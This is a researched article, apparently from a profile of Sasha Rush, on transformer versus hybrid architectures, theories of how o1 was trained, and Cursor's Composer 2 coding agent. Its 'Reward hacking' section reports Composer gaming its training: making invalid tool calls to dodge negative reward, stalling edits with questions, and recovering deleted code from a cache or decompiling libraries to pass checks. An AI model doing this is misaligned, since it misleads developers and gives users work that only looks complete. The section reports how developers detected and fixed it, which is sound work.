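The strongest challenge to the pure transformer has come from hybrid models, which keep a few attention layers for recall and use layers that need less computation for the rest. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), by Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia, compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same text. The pure Mamba models did well on many tasks but fell behind the transformer on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and Nvidia expected it to generate text up to eight times as fast.

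Large open-weight models followed. Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) replaced most of its attention layers with Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses full attention in one of every four layers and a form of linear attention in the other three. Its largest open version at its release in February 2026 had 397 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, a smaller model from October 2025, has the same ratio of linear to full attention layers.

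Other developers have stayed with attention or returned to it. The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid with 456 billion parameters in January 2025, then went back to full attention in all layers for its M2 model that October. It explained that hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but were weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for running them was less mature. Rush had predicted this caution, though MiniMax did try the alternative at scale first. Kimi K2.5, the base of the Composer 2 model that Rush helped train at Cursor, is also a transformer.

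Companies with closed models disclose much less. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer in 2023, and Google described Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 as a transformer with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the many small networks in each layer. Newer closed models could be hybrids without outsiders knowing. This makes the bet harder to judge, since closed models lead most benchmarks.

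### What counts as "Transformer-like"

Mixture-of-experts models seem to count as transformers for the bet, as long as the experts are transformers. A trader on Manifold reported asking Rush, who said so. The report is second-hand, but it matches ordinary usage of the term.

By early December 2026, no statement from Rush or Frankle had surfaced on how the bet would treat hybrid models. When the bet came up on Latent Space in 2023, Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla said much of it depended on what counts as attention. Frankle joked that even a plain fully connected network is a transformer "with very simple attention", and that Rush had better be generous to him.

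Other forecasting questions define transformers differently, which affects which models count. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to be the main way information moves between tokens, but accepts linear attention. Qwen3.5 easily qualifies. Nemotron-H probably doesn't, even though the mathematics of its Mamba layers is close to that of linear attention. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* is more lenient. It counts any recognizable transformer with modifications and excludes only designs at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks, so most hybrids would qualify.

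The bet's wording is closer to the lenient rule, because "Transformer-like" is broader than "transformer". A hybrid still has the transformer's stack of layers and some of its attention. Rush could fairly object to a model that is nine-tenths Mamba, since a state space model inspired the bet. But he would also need such a model to lead on most benchmarks, and no developer has announced one that does. Frankle is therefore very likely to win, even if hybrids count for Rush.

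Forecasters on two sites have leaned toward Frankle's side, but with very different confidence. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, his chance of winning stood at 56 percent on 17 August 2025 and 64 percent on 19 April 2026. On Metaculus, a similar question from 2024 stood at 90 percent on 21 September 2025, with only 16 forecasters, and at 98 percent on 3 November. Its wording is stricter, covering "transformer models" and not "Transformer-like" ones, so the definition cannot explain its higher odds. The Manifold price looks too low. One Manifold trader who had bet on Rush's side sold their position after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

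## Test-time computation, coding agents and open models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a higher reward. The company also reported that o1 improved with more test-time computation, the computation a model uses while answering. Neither requires more pretraining text.

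OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1. Late that year, Rush and Ritter's talk *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* set out four possible explanations, based on published papers, conversations with experts and social media rumours. They started from OpenAI's statement that "highly data-efficient" training with reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make good use of its chain of thought. They took this to mean that o1 was trained on a limited set of problems with answers a computer could check, and that the extra computation took the form of text the model wrote.

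### Four explanations of o1

If $x$ is a problem and $z$ a chain of reasoning, the chance of a correct answer is an average over all the chains the model might write:

$$p(\text{correct}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\,p(\text{correct}\mid x,z)\,\big]$$

Training should raise this number, but there are too many possible chains to add up, so a training method has to sample some and learn from the successful ones. The four explanations differ in how the model finds the chains that work.

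| Explanation | What the model generates | What checks it | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Many complete solutions to each problem | A test of the final answer | The solutions that pass |
| Process rewards | Solutions built with guidance at each step | A learned score for each step, then a test of the final answer | The guided solutions that pass |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | A tree of alternative next steps | A learned guide, then a test of the final answer | The results of the search, which also improve the guide |
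| Learning to correct | A failed solution followed by a successful correction | A test of the final answer | The whole text, including the mistake |

Guess and check is the simplest and had worked in earlier research, but it wastes a lot of computation on bad attempts. Rush and Ritter also saw no evidence that it would teach a model to plan or detect its own mistakes, as o1 seemed to do.

Process rewards reduce the waste by scoring partial solutions. To score one, the training procedure can have the model complete it ten times. If six of the completions reach the right answer, the score is 0.6. A second model then learns to predict such scores, which takes less computation than calculating them each time. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 post that Rush co-wrote, showed that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 8 billion on a set of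 competition mathematics problems, given enough attempts guided by this kind of score at answer time. Rush and Ritter doubted that step scores were enough to produce planning, and o1 appeared to generate and evaluate its steps in a single chain of thought.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The equivalent for language explores a tree of possible reasoning steps. One standard rule picks the next step to explore by the highest value of

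$$\frac{w}{n}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n}}$$

where $n$ is how often the search has tried a step, $w$ is how often that led to a correct answer, and $n_{\text{parent}}$ counts the visits to the point before it. Suppose one step has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and another has failed in its only try. With $\alpha = 1$, their values are 1.09 and 1.55, so the search goes back to the neglected step. This approach had the most impressive record in games, but it is complicated, and keeping many unfinished solutions open is expensive. Comments from OpenAI and rumours also pointed away from it.

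The "learning to correct" explanation fits o1's visible behaviour best. In one version, a program searches a tree and writes out the whole search, dead ends included, as one continuous text. A model trained on such texts learns to back out of mistakes without a separate search program. The training is complex, though, and there was little evidence that it worked at scale. A model may learn to ignore the failed attempts, or the mistakes in its training examples may not resemble its own.

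The slides do not identify a winner. The best evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for the reasoning model R1. To train an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems, sampled a group of solutions to each, and rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek reported that it also tried process rewards and tree search, but neither worked well.

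This is close to guess and check, except that the model also learns from failures, which become less likely. R1-Zero did go back and correct itself, which undercuts Rush and Ritter's main objection. Some of that ability may have come from pretraining, since Zichen Liu and colleagues found similar self-corrections in DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. The result shows that a simple method can produce a model like o1, but not that OpenAI used that method.

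### The two stages of Composer 2

Rush later worked on a similar approach for programming. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists him among 54 contributors. The list also includes Charlie Snell and Niklas Muennighoff, whom he and Ritter had thanked in their talk. Muennighoff had led the 2023 study of repeated data.

Composer 2 is a coding agent. Given a task and a codebase, it can read and edit files, run commands, search the code or the web, and use the results to choose its next step. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token.

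In the first stage, Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on text that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase then used passages of up to 256,000 tokens, followed by a brief round of training on example coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's private codebase fell steadily during training.

To find out whether a lower loss made a better agent, the team ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters. They gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, his summary for Cursor's blog, Rush wrote that better base knowledge was "reliably translating into a better agent". Three copies of one model are weak evidence for "reliably". Still,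 the experiment addresses whether better prediction makes a model more useful, the question raised by OpenAI's loss figures, more directly than a comparison of different companies' models does.

Cursor chose Kimi as its base model even though DeepSeek V3.2 predicted the company's code better, with a total loss of 11.75 million against Kimi's 13.81 million. Kimi scored 83.2 percent on a test of coding knowledge, compared with DeepSeek's 68.9 percent, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored the candidates' scores on agent tasks because reinforcement learning can change them drastically.

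The second stage is reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The model makes several attempts at each task. Cursor rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, then compares each attempt with the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A common variant also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor avoids this division because it exaggerates trivial differences. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. After the division, the last attempt's $A_i$ is −1.73, the same as if it had earned 0.

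Cursor never trains on the same task twice in this stage. Running so many attempts takes a lot of ordinary computing power as well as graphics processors. Each attempt gets its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and each of Cursor's clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines.

### Teaching a model how long to work

More test-time computation can help with a hard bug, but it is annoying when the user wants a variable renamed. Cursor therefore subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward:

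$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The quantity $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the penalty curve. One more unit of effort adds $(1+kx)^{-q}$ to the penalty. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, the first unit adds about 1, but after 99 units another adds only 0.1. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly and less strongly to cut long tasks short. The model also learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once.

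A long task can involve more text than a model can read at once. When that happens, Composer summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The reward for the final result applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed later. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarizing prompt.

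Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do. One test compares the model's average score with its best-of-$K$ score, which counts a task as solved if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. If training only made the model more consistent, the average should rise while the best-of-$K$ score stays flat. Both rose for Composer 2, and Rush wrote that this suggests the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

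But the best-of-$K$ score can also rise when a rare solution becomes common. If a model solves a task in 1 percent of attempts, it has a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If training raises the rate to 10 percent, that chance becomes 81 percent, even though the model could already find the solution. Cursor's result counts against the idea that training only narrows the model's choices, but it does not show that the model found new solutions.

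The scores below all come from tests that Cursor ran with its own tools.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models of March 2026, at a lower cost per task. Its biggest gain over Kimi is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. CursorBench tasks are more realistic in some ways than those in the public test SWE-bench. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter. But the CursorBench tasks also closely resemble what Cursor trained the model to do. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi's developer reported a score of 73.0 with its own setup,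 which would leave Composer 2 with hardly any lead. The table compares only finished models, so it doesn't show how much each training stage contributed.

### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning depends on whatever checks the model's work. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward, or avoids a low one, without doing what its developers wanted. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how this happened at Cursor in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company trains Composer on how users respond to it as well as on simulated sessions, and can release an updated version about every five hours.

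Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these examples from training. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned it a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success. An attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded, so breaking the call is the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then earns −1, which makes trying the better choice.

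A second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a question. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, since a user who wants working code will notice when they don't get it. The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and a user may at first be happy with code whose faults appear months later.

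Simulated tasks have their own loopholes. For the next version, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor created some tasks by deleting a feature from a codebase and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Both solutions would pass guess and check, which tests only the final result. Cursor caught them with AI tools that monitor the agent's actions.

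### Rush on coding agents

When Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, Rush wrote on the forum Hacker News that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning after pretraining, which it considered the best route to "a strong interactive agent". In his summary of Composer 2 five months later, he gave more weight to the base model, though the two statements are compatible.

Rush discussed coding agents at length in an April 2026 interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)*. According to the hosts' summary, they talked about how much recent progress came from better ways of using models as well as from better models. They also discussed the limits on how much information an agent can consider at once, the difficulty of finding bugs, and how much human oversight agents need. The hosts described him as optimistic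 and sceptical.

Jackson and colleagues, who work with Rush at Cursor, argue that programming suits this kind of training partly because a computer is easy to simulate accurately, so a model can practise in conditions very close to real use. The person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. That would explain why agents do better at well-defined coding tasks than at working out what someone meant, and suggests the method will spread more slowly to work that software cannot check.

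### Open models and academic research

Rush and Ritter ended their 2024 talk by saying that having open-source versions of o1 is "critical". Rush had made a broader case for open models two years earlier, when he told Potts about BigScience, a project run by Hugging Face in which about a thousand people from around the world trained a language model. The model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters. The organizers applied to the French government for computing power and got full use of a large public supercomputer for about a year.

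Rush said that training a model of that size "might just be outside the scope of something academics can do", but that it was "really important that it not just be something large companies can do". He saw organizations like BigScience as a middle way. When Potts asked what stopped universities from doing the same, Rush was less sure. He agreed that nothing inherent prevented it, and the project had cost a lot of money but not an impossible amount. The hard part was gathering the computing power and enough people who could agree on what to build.

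He also wondered, with good reason, whether some organization would have to train a bigger model every year to keep up with the companies. BLOOM was large, but it was trained on far too little data to make the best use of its parameters. It used about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends.

Rush also worked on smaller open models that were cheaper to improve. T0 (2021), another BigScience project, had 11 billion parameters and was trained on many language tasks rewritten as plain instructions. It often did better than models up to 16 times its size on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Zephyr (2023) is an open 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, further trained on conversations and ratings produced by OpenAI's closed models. It scored higher than Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench.

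Composer 2 shows how valuable an open model can be to a company that did not train it. Cursor was slow to acknowledge this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Composer* that Cursor announced the first Composer without saying whether it had started from an existing model. When someone on Hacker News asked Rush directly, he replied with the comment about focusing on reinforcement learning. Willison called his answers on the subject "evasive", though Rush did deny a rumour that an earlier Cursor preview model came from xAI's Grok.

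Cursor also left Kimi out of its March 2026 launch post for Composer 2. The connection came out after Kimi employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot, which makes Kimi, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership. Rush thanked the Kimi team in his summary of the technical report.

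Cursor's Lee Robinson said in a post quoted by Dataconomy that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Kimi. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computation as the base model had taken, but avoided the cost of pretraining a trillion-parameter model from scratch.

Kimi only partly fits what Rush hoped for in 2022. It lets others build on a very large model, but a company trained it and could keep the next one closed. BigScience was an attempt to let people outside such companies train a very large model themselves.

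Anyone who downloads an open model can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. This common objection counts more against publishing a dangerous model than against Rush's argument about who should be able to build large models, because a public project could train one and restrict access to it. BigScience published BLOOM under a licence that bans certain harmful uses, but a licence cannot physically prevent them.

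Rush defended academic research more generally. He told Potts that industry's work on deep learning was remarkable but "extremely narrow", and that Facebook was not like Bell Labs, the company laboratory once known for research across many fields. He thought most startups probably shouldn't do research, because they have to work out how to make money and rarely have time for careful work. He also worried about how much researchers rely on free software such as PyTorch, which is maintained by a fairly small number of people at companies.

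### AI safety and extinction risk

Few direct statements by Rush about AI safety are known, and none about extinction risk had been found by early December 2026. The closest is from 2022, when Potts said the thought of GPT-4 had kept him awake with "existential dread" and asked whether Rush worried too. Rush set aside the effects on society and called the rapid change "an interesting problem to have". He added that it had challenged his expectations, sometimes in disturbing ways.

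Rush expected realistic video generated from text to be "pretty upending" within a couple of years, and said he had trouble convincing himself that a video he was watching wasn't real.

The Gradient Podcast says in its description of a 2024 interview that his research aims to make language systems "safe, fast, and controllable". The phrase refers here to how systems behave when they generate text, not to whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.
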